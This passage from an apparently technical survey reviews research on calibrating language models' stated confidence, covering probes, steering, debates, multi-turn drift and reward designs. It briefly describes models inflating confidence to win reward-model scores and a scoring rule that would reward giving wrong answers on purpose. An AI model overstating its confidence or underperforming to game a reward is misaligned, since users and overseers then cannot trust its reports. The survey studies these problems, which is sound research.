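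A shared mistake about correctness could also explain these numbers. If a model misjudges an answer's chance of being correct, and that misjudgment affects both its rating and its decision to commit, the remainder will predict the decision but not correctness. The analysis can't distinguish this from a disposition to commit. The design also makes shared mistakes likely, because the confidence and commitment requests both show the model its earlier answer in nearly the same words. Token probability, by contrast, comes from the original question, and Kim and Kang's experiments showed how much its AUROC depends on the prompt.

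On either reading, asking whether to stand by a refund does not give the shop an independent check on the assistant's confidence, because the two replies share errors. The decision is still somewhat informative, since every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

### What probes find in the activations

Kumaran also examined the activations of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with two linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's activations, and researchers fit the weights so that the sum predicts something of interest. One probe predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer, and the other whether the answer was right. Both used activations from just after the answer, before the model was asked to commit or abstain.

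The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness probe only 0.66. When the probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, these values fell to 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the decision signal appeared later. The decision signal also formed two clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, and the model later abstained on 15.3%.

A probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Cosine similarity compares two directions and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Kumaran's decision and correctness probes had a cosine similarity of −0.01.

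Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation between accuracy and stated confidence in three families of open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions correlated with the actual shares at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it rated its chances without solving the problem. The cosine similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

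Almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so finding two perpendicular directions is not very remarkable. Miao and Ungar checked for this by fitting ten directions to accuracy and ten to stated confidence, then measuring the angles between the two groups. The mean angle was between 76° and 80°, depending on the layer, compared with 79° for random groups. The two groups are therefore about as unrelated as random ones.

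Even so, two signals can rise and fall together when their directions are perpendicular. The axes on a chart of height and weight are perpendicular, but taller people still tend to weigh more. If $h$ is the vector of activations, $\Sigma$ is its covariance across questions, and $u$ and $v$ are the weights of two probes, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u\cdot h,\;v\cdot h)=u^{\top}\Sigma v$$

This can be far from zero when $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular. A developer therefore can't infer from a cosine similarity near zero how closely stated confidence follows accuracy, and has to compare the stated numbers with the outcomes.

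Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information needed for good confidence statements but doesn't use it when it generates a number. Their probe does show that the information can be extracted. But they trained the probe on answers they had already marked right or wrong, and the model doesn't have those marks when it answers. The probe may also be detecting how hard the question is, since it uses activations from before the answer begins.

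Other probes have found less hidden knowledge. Kumaran's correctness probe did about as well as a combination of token probability and two kinds of stated confidence, all available without looking inside the model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting language model and found that a probe and the model's stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time.

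A correction based on past results could remove much of that calibration error without access to the activations. But the probe stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from other news sources, where that correction might no longer work. On questions from a sports site, the probe's ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar also claim an effect they call reasoning contamination. They compared a prompt that asked only for confidence with one that asked for both confidence and a solution. With the first prompt, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, and with the second it fell as low as −0.63. But the second prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, so the model hadn't done any working when it gave the number. The result shows that adding a second task to the prompt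 changes the activations, not that working through a problem spoils the confidence stated afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems was in fact much more informative when stated after solving them than before.

### Changing the signal to see what it does

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. If the model's behavior changes, the vector's direction has some influence on that behavior.

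In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used steering to study when a model declines to answer. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it answered 63.7% correctly. When they added an option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. The token probability from the first round predicted whether it would abstain far better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

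The researchers ran the causal test on Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They picked 25 questions on which the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than the option to abstain, and 25 on which the difference was small. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the test questions. Steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

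The experiment shows that researchers can control abstention by changing the model's activations, but it is weaker evidence that the model bases the decision on an estimate of correctness. The researchers built the vector from the difference between the probabilities of answering and abstaining, so adding it should change how often the model abstains. They also calculated that 67% of the effect passed through a shift in confidence, but this has the same weakness because their measure of confidence subtracts the probability of abstaining.

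Kumaran and colleagues also manipulated token probability rather than stated confidence, which they used only as a predictor. Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models they tested, even after they accounted for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran's later experiment comes closer to testing stated confidence. Kumaran derived a vector for Gemma 4 from the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence, before the model had the option to abstain. He removed what this vector shared with a similar vector for token probability, then added the rest when the model was about to decide whether to abstain. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

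Kumaran ran this test on one model, with 200 questions per condition, and did not repeat it on Gemma 3, where the vectors for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate. Kumaran claims that the report and the decision draw on the same internal state. The test does not show that the reported number causes the decision.

Miao and Ungar steered the model's stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence was 45% without steering, 18% when steered down and 86% when steered up with equal strength. They then used their accuracy probe to set the steering strength for each question, which cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B. Most of the improvement comes from the probe, which supplies the target confidence, while steering makes the model report it. A company able to run such a probe could use its estimate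 directly, but one that rents its model over the internet usually can't see the activations the probe needs.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt contains the threshold. They told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given percentage and to abstain otherwise, and varied the percentage from 0 to 100. From its choices, they estimated the instructed threshold $T_{50}$ at which it would abstain half the time. Leaving out a small term for difficulty, this is

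$$T_{50}\approx 1.80\,c-97.6$$

where $c$ is its confidence in percent, measured from token probability. At a confidence of 80%, the formula gives about 46%. If the prompt told the model to answer whenever its confidence was above 60%, it would abstain more often than not, although its confidence was well above the limit. Gemma 3 27B erred in the opposite direction and hardly ever abstained until the instructed threshold reached 80%. The wording of the prompt was partly to blame. The researchers had another model write 20 rewordings, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions when the instructed threshold was 100%. A shop that writes "only approve refunds if you are more than 90% sure" in its prompt can't assume that the model will apply that limit. Software that compares the reported number with 0.90 applies it exactly, though the number itself may still be wrong.

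### Debates

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that confidence climbs without justification. It reports 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one both models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

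A debate is a good test of confidence because exactly one side wins. The two sides' chances of winning always average 50%, however good the speeches are, so any rise in their average confidence is inflation. This let the researchers measure overconfidence without deciding who had won.

The models' average stated chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the final ones. Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves in three versions of the test. In the first, they told each model that its opponent was equally capable. In the second, they also told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. In the third, each model could see the other's stated chances.

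| | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, stated chances visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Confidence rose in every version. Telling the models the right answer lowered their average starting confidence to 50%, but the average still rose by seven points during the debate. A difference in skill can't explain the increase, since both sides were the same model.

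Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to put their chances of winning above 75%. That is slightly too strong, because each model stated its chances before seeing the opponent's latest speech. Two well-calibrated debaters with different information can occasionally both be confident, but there is a limit to how often this can happen.

Sixty debates have 60 winners. If debaters who state 75% confidence or more win at least three quarters of the time, there can be at most 80 such statements, and at most 20 of them can come from losers. Every debate in which both sides state 75% or more includes one of those losers, so there can be at most 20 such debates, but the study found 37.

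In these results, the models were estimating their chance of winning an argument after being assigned a side to defend. People in that position are overconfident too. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters estimated their chance of winning at 65% on average. A support assistant doesn't normally defend a position, although it comes close when a customer disputes its decision. The experiment doesn't show how much confidence would rise in that case, or whether the newest models still behave this way.

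### Ordinary conversation

A model's confidence should rise as it gets more information during a conversation, but not merely because the conversation has gone on longer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates these two causes. A model has to guess a secret city or object from hints that arrive one at a time. For a city, the first hints might be that it is in Asia, lies inland and has a tropical climate. The model guesses after each hint, and the researchers measure its confidence.

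To test the effect of conversation length, researchers replaced the newest hint with a placebo, an exchange that adds text but no information. For example, the placebo might be the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." They then compared accuracy and confidence before the hint, after the real hint and after the placebo. If confidence depends on information, it should rise after the real hint and stay the same after the placebo.

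The researchers' own measure was the best at telling real hints from placebos. They asked the model whether the hints so far left only one possible answer, gave it two options, and recorded the token probability of "yes". This comparison ranks the methods, but it doesn't by itself show that stated confidence climbs when a conversation contains only filler.

Stated confidence did poorly on the main test, but it did not always climb. On the city game, Llama 3.1 8B guessed correctly about 15% of the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy at each stage of the conversation was 75 percentage points. Its confidence was therefore close to 90% on average, which left little room to rise, and it had a slight tendency to fall as real hints accumulated. On quiz questions with increasingly specific clues, the same model's confidence did tend to rise. Zhang and colleagues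 tested only open models from the 2024 Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested newer models for a different effect. A model that keeps elaborating on its own answer might treat its earlier text as evidence and become more confident. The study asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a question followed by four requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" As a control, each model also answered the same question five times in separate conversations. Harshavardhan preregistered the prediction that confidence would rise over the conversation.

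Self-reported confidence did not rise significantly in any of the three models. It fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.029) and rose by 0.7 points in GPT-5.2 and 0.1 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The sample was very small, with 15 questions per model in the long conversations. Even the result for Claude is uncertain, since a standard correction for testing three models would require a p-value below about 0.017. Most of the drop in Claude's confidence came from five open-ended questions, where it fell from about 87% to 78%. One of the follow-up requests also asked the model what it was most and least confident about, which could prompt doubt.

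Harshavardhan reports that GPT-5.2's calibration error rose from 0.355 to 0.629 over the conversation. The model's stated confidence hardly changed, so nearly all of that rise must come from changes in which answers the study counted as right. Because a third of the questions had no single correct answer, the rise is weak evidence of confidence inflation.

### Wording that shifts confidence

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" in their working. *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses regression to find which phrases in the working go with higher or lower confidence in the final answer. It tests nine open models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions and measures confidence as the token probability of the chosen option, so the results may not apply to stated confidence.

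Some of the links between wording and confidence are counterintuitive. In two versions of DeepSeek-R1, "perhaps" and phrases containing "wait" were associated with higher confidence. In one of those versions, "double check" and "make sure" were associated with lower confidence. Such words may influence the model, or they may appear more often in certain kinds of problems.

Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Calibration error fell in seven of the nine models, and they conclude that suppressing the phrases improves calibration without reducing accuracy. Their results don't support that for every model. In the Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1, ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy fell from 62% to 25%. The conclusion holds better for Phi-4 mini, whose ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.128 while its accuracy barely changed.

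The researchers also ran the opposite test, telling the models to use the phrases. If the phrases inflate confidence, calibration should have worsened, but it improved (ECE fell) in five of the nine models. An instruction about wording can change the whole course of a model's reasoning, so neither test isolates the effect of the phrases.

### Does longer reasoning inflate confidence?

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that a model's confidence can rise when its accuracy does not. In this account, the model settles on a first hypothesis as soon as it starts to reason. Each word it writes depends on the words before it, so later steps tend to support that hypothesis. The model then bases its confidence on how consistent the reasoning looks, so more reasoning adds apparent support and raises confidence without changing the answer.

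Suppose a model's first hypothesis is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and the model never revises it. Accuracy then stays at $1-\varepsilon$ however long the model reasons. If $\varepsilon=0.4$, accuracy is 60%, and if confidence climbs from 70% to 90% during the reasoning, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 to 30 points.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the first hypothesis settles whether the answer is right. If the model can change its mind, let $r$ be the chance that it corrects a wrong start and $s$ the chance that it abandons a right one. Accuracy is then

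$$\mathrm{Acc}=(1-\varepsilon)(1-s)+\varepsilon r$$

With $\varepsilon=0.4$, $r=0.5$ and $s=0.05$, accuracy rises from 60% to 77%. As confidence rises from 70% to 90%, as before, the gap between the two grows only from 10 to 13 points. With a slightly higher $r$, it would not grow at all. Hiremath and Hiremath concede that real models can revise their first hypothesis partway through, especially when they reason at length. The assumption is therefore least plausible for long reasoning, which is also where the question matters most, because developers use long reasoning for the accuracy it often adds.

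The paper's example of consistency also weakens the argument that confidence must rise. The example is the share of the reasoning that supports the first hypothesis. If every step has an 80% chance of supporting that hypothesis, the expected share is 80% after ten steps and still 80% after a thousand, so confidence based on that share would not rise with length.

Hiremath and Hiremath tested the idea on 47 trick questions with four limits on reasoning length. Only Llama-3.1-8B produced results at more than one length. Its ECE was 0.104 with light reasoning (about 128 tokens), 0.050 with medium (512) and 0.015 with heavy (2,048). Calibration therefore improved as the reasoning got longer, which is the opposite of what the argument implies.

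Even that improvement is doubtful. Only 574 of the 1,368 requests to the study's two models gave a usable reply. The paper also reports average confidence more than 25 points above accuracy at every length. That gap and the reported ECE can't both describe the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

The coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study also don't fit the predicted pattern, since their confidence fell during a run even when the run succeeded. Longer reasoning could still inflate confidence in other tasks. To show this, researchers would need to give one model the same questions at several reasoning lengths and find that its stated confidence rose more than its accuracy.

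## How do training and prompting raise or correct stated confidence?

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer or that a program can mark as correct. Post-training tends to leave the model overconfident. A reward that penalizes inaccurate confidence can correct much of this on questions like those used in training, but less on unfamiliar ones. Prompts can also change the confidence a model reports, but some that improve calibration do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

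### Training on human preferences

The best-known evidence is two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, an exam-style test with four options per question. The two generally matched before post-training, but the match was much worse afterwards. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) shows the same change in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The GPT-4 plots use the token probability of each option, so they don't show how post-training affected stated confidence.

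In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that preference training is a likely cause of overstated confidence. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The assistant then learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model favors confident answers, the assistant can raise its score by reporting more confidence, even if its answers don't improve.

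To test for this, the researchers took answers that people had preferred or rejected and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. They gave reward models each answer twice, once with a random confidence of 7 or more and once with 3 or less. The reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, even for answers that people had rejected. The effect also appeared in finished assistants. On a test of everyday knowledge, the confidence stated by two published models varied widely before preference training but was mostly at the top of the scale afterward.

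Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on answers that people preferred and to low confidence on answers they rejected. With Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems, expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than with ordinary preference training.

The second correction leaves the reward model alone. The software removes the stated confidence $s$ (from 0 to 1) before scoring the answer, then adjusts the score:

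$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence and $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model reported 0.9, and loses 0.8 if it reported 0.1. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so reporting either 0 or 1 always earns the highest reward. This encourages high confidence on above-average answers and low confidence on below-average ones, but gives the model no incentive to report an accurate value in between, although it did lower ECE in the researchers' tests. Both corrections also assume that people tend to prefer correct answers.

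### Confidence in its own answer and in a user's

Post-training also introduces a chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effects of the training and the template separately. They tested pre-trained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, running the post-trained versions with and without the template.

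On MMLU, post-training raised the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19, and adding the template raised it to 0.22, so post-training caused most of the increase. The effect varied greatly between models. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B but only from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy improved by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the template. Confidence stated as a percentage was already badly calibrated before post-training, with an average ECE of 0.39, which rose to 0.61 afterwards.

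The researchers then tested for what they call ownership bias. They gave each post-trained model a question and a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's own earlier message or in the user's message. All six models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's message.

| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in its own answer | Extra calibration error (ECE) |
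|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 16 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 0.179 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 0.261 |

These figures are averages over the six models. The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the average for confidence expressed in words, measured in percentage points. Individual models ranged from 2.5 points (Llama 3.1 70B) to 46 points (Qwen3 30B).

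A developer can use this result by copying the assistant's answer into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be right. The method takes one extra request and no retraining, and it works with services that return only text. In the experiment, it removed the extra calibration error shown in the table.

The benefit could be much smaller for the online shop. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the models rate all four options for each question, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The shop's assistant rates only the decision it has chosen, which is more often right. If it were right 80% of the time and reported 85% confidence on average, lowering its confidence by 18 points would move it from five points too high to 13 points too low.

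### What a reward charges for overconfidence

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$ regardless of the confidence $c$ the model reports, so this reward does not penalize overconfidence.

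Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a cost by subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

As before, $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected squared error, derived in the first section, is $p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$, which is lowest when the model reports the true probability. Subtracting this penalty from the expected reward for correctness, which is $p$, gives

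$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

Suppose the shop's assistant makes a refund decision that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Reported confidence | Expected reward, right or wrong only | Expected reward with the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The formula also shows why the new reward shouldn't reduce accuracy. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$, so the best answer is still the one most likely to be right. A reward made only of the Brier penalty would not ensure this, because the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. With the combined reward, that answer earns 0, while the honest 70% answer earns 0.49 on average.

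Some proper scoring rules are unsafe to combine with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, subtracts a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a correct answer earns 1 and the model honestly reports 50% confidence in an answer with an even chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and report zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded rule, whose penalty can't grow without limit.

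### Accuracy and calibration under the new reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to be sure. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

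| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model rating its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

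The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward appears to have reported 100% confidence on nearly every question. A model that always reports 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.5, and this model's results match that pattern on both groups of questions. Its ECE on HotpotQA still fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because it answered more questions correctly. On the unfamiliar sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, so the training did inflate confidence there.

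Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking Out Loud* that training models to reason, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, improved the calibration of their stated confidence on tasks that need reasoning. But small reasoning models answered "I don't know" less often on factual questions. Models also tended to state higher confidence after shorter reasoning. This is the opposite of what we would expect if long reasoning inflated confidence, but it may be because easy questions need less reasoning.

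The Brier penalty cut ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. Its effect on discrimination was more modest. The model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with the 0.235 it would have scored by always reporting its overall accuracy of 62.1%. On the unfamiliar sets, its ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the right-or-wrong model but still large. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

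Part of the gain could have come from prompting the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Damani and colleagues checked this by giving the same prompt to the model trained only to be right. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

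A second experiment, with training on mathematics problems, gave similar results. ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with the Brier penalty, compared with 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward. On unfamiliar sets, it was 0.25 compared with 0.49. A version that first imitated written analyses of uncertainty had a lower ECE of 0.18 on the unfamiliar sets, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the model before any training.

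### Training the confidence tokens directly

Reinforcement learning has to sample a confidence value before it can reward it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the sampling. After the model has answered, their method reads the probability $q_i$ that it gives to each whole percentage from 0 to 100 as its next token, and minimizes the expected squared error:

$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(z-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

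For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, each percentage $i$ has an expected error of $p(1-p)+(i/100-p)^2$. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to $p$, such as 67% when $p$ is 0.667. The method requires only labels showing whether each training answer was right, so nobody has to supply a correct confidence value.

Li and colleagues trained three open models on HotpotQA and tested them on four other datasets covering school mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning, and common misconceptions.

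| | HotpotQA: ECE before | ECE after | Mean of four unfamiliar sets: ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The method worked very well for two models on familiar questions, but Qwen2.5-7B was still badly overconfident after training. All three models improved less on the unfamiliar sets. Some of the improvement carried over when the models were asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage. The trained models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods tested.

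### Models that rarely report low confidence

A model that almost never reports low confidence learns very slowly to do so. As the first section explained, Qwen3-8B became better calibrated under a Brier reward without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trace this to the size of the training updates. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model reports confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that report, and $J$ the average expected reward over all the values it might report. The push on the model's internal score for value $i$, written $\eta_i$, is

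$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model reports either 0.95 or the correct 0.30. If it reports 0.30 half the time, the push toward 0.30 is about 0.106. If it reports 0.30 only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.004, some 25 times weaker, even though the model needs much more correction. The ConfTuner loss has the same form, so that method could also be slow when a model starts out reporting a narrow range of confidence values. This might help explain its weak result with Qwen2.5-7B, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

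Wang and colleagues found that three current open models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers to training questions. After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-8B's confidence still fell too little on harder problems. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

One remedy is to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If half of the 50 answers were right, the right ones got a target of 0.75 and the wrong ones got 0.25. They then selected equal numbers of examples for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would have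 been exactly 0 or 1. Starting from the model trained on these examples improved calibration and discrimination with five training methods, and accuracy stayed about the same.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows what can happen when training lacks low-confidence examples. Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state in a single reply the confidence that ten sampled answers would reveal. The target depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan limited training to questions where the most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers.

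The experiment failed. AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the share of answers with near-maximum confidence rose from 97.7% to 98.4%. The rule had removed 893 of the 2,000 training questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Almost all the remaining targets were close to 95%, so the model could match them by reporting 95% every time.

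Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change that was not in the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 of token entropy. Training on the same targets in shuffled order gave only 0.501, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the gain. But the model now almost always reported either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated at 5% and on 77.1% of those it rated at 95%, so it remained poorly calibrated. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, about the same as with the rule in place, so excluding the wrong answers had not prevented the drop. The second result needs a new test because Cacioli chose the change after seeing why the first attempt had failed.

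### Agents that learn from the final outcome

For an agent, a developer may care more about whether the whole task will succeed than whether the current step is right. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the outcome of the task. The agent states a confidence $c_t$ at every step $t$. When the task ends, with $Y$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step earns

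$$r_t=1-(c_t-Y)^2$$

As with a single answer, the best report at each step is the true probability of eventual success, given everything that has happened so far.

Hathidara first trained on recorded runs in three simulated environments for household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. The table's second-to-last column comes from a predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column comes from the trained confidence after removing what those two variables explain.

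| | AUROC before | AUROC after | Step number and output length only | After removing their effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, the simple predictor did better than the trained confidence. Similarly, the stated confidence of the agents that Lin and colleagues tested did not consistently beat the step number. Training still helped, because the untrained agent's confidence was close to chance (0.479 to 0.534) after the same adjustment.

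The form of the reward made little difference to AUROC on WebShop. Six forms gave values from 0.820 to 0.882, and the differences were within the margin of error. One of the six, which reached 0.839, penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. That is not a proper scoring rule, and it rewards exaggeration. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so this test can't show whether exaggeration harmed calibration. The comparison with the untrained agent is also less impressive than it looks, because that agent gave a readable confidence in only 8% of its replies. The software counted each missing value as 0.5, so the agent's AUROC could hardly have been far from chance.

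Hathidara also trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the share of tasks it completed did not fall. Four versions of the calibration reward raised AUROC over the first three steps by 0.048 to 0.101. Rewarding the agent only for giving a readable confidence raised it by 0.019, which may be chance. Most of the improvement came from recognizing which tasks the agent would fail. The agent had much more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. The shop's support agent, trained the same way, might recognize that customs disputes usually go badly but miss that today's dispute is going well. Each version had only one training run, so repeating the runs could change how the versions rank.

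### How far the training transfers

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. The study used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted how much probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from topics absent from the training data.

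The average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. But the model wrote its confidence as a number before training, while afterward the researchers read it from a probe, the kind of small classifier described in the previous section, which they had trained together with the model. Some of the increase may therefore come from using the probe. Miao and Ungar's probe reached a correlation of 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B on other questions without any change to the model. Yax and colleagues' trained network also can't answer questions anymore, so a developer would have to run it alongside the original model.

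The trained predictions followed accuracy closely only on questions similar to the training data. On less familiar ones, they followed output consistency, which is how strongly the model favors one option over the others. With $M$ options and an entropy $H$ that measures how widely its probability spreads over them, consistency is

$$\mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

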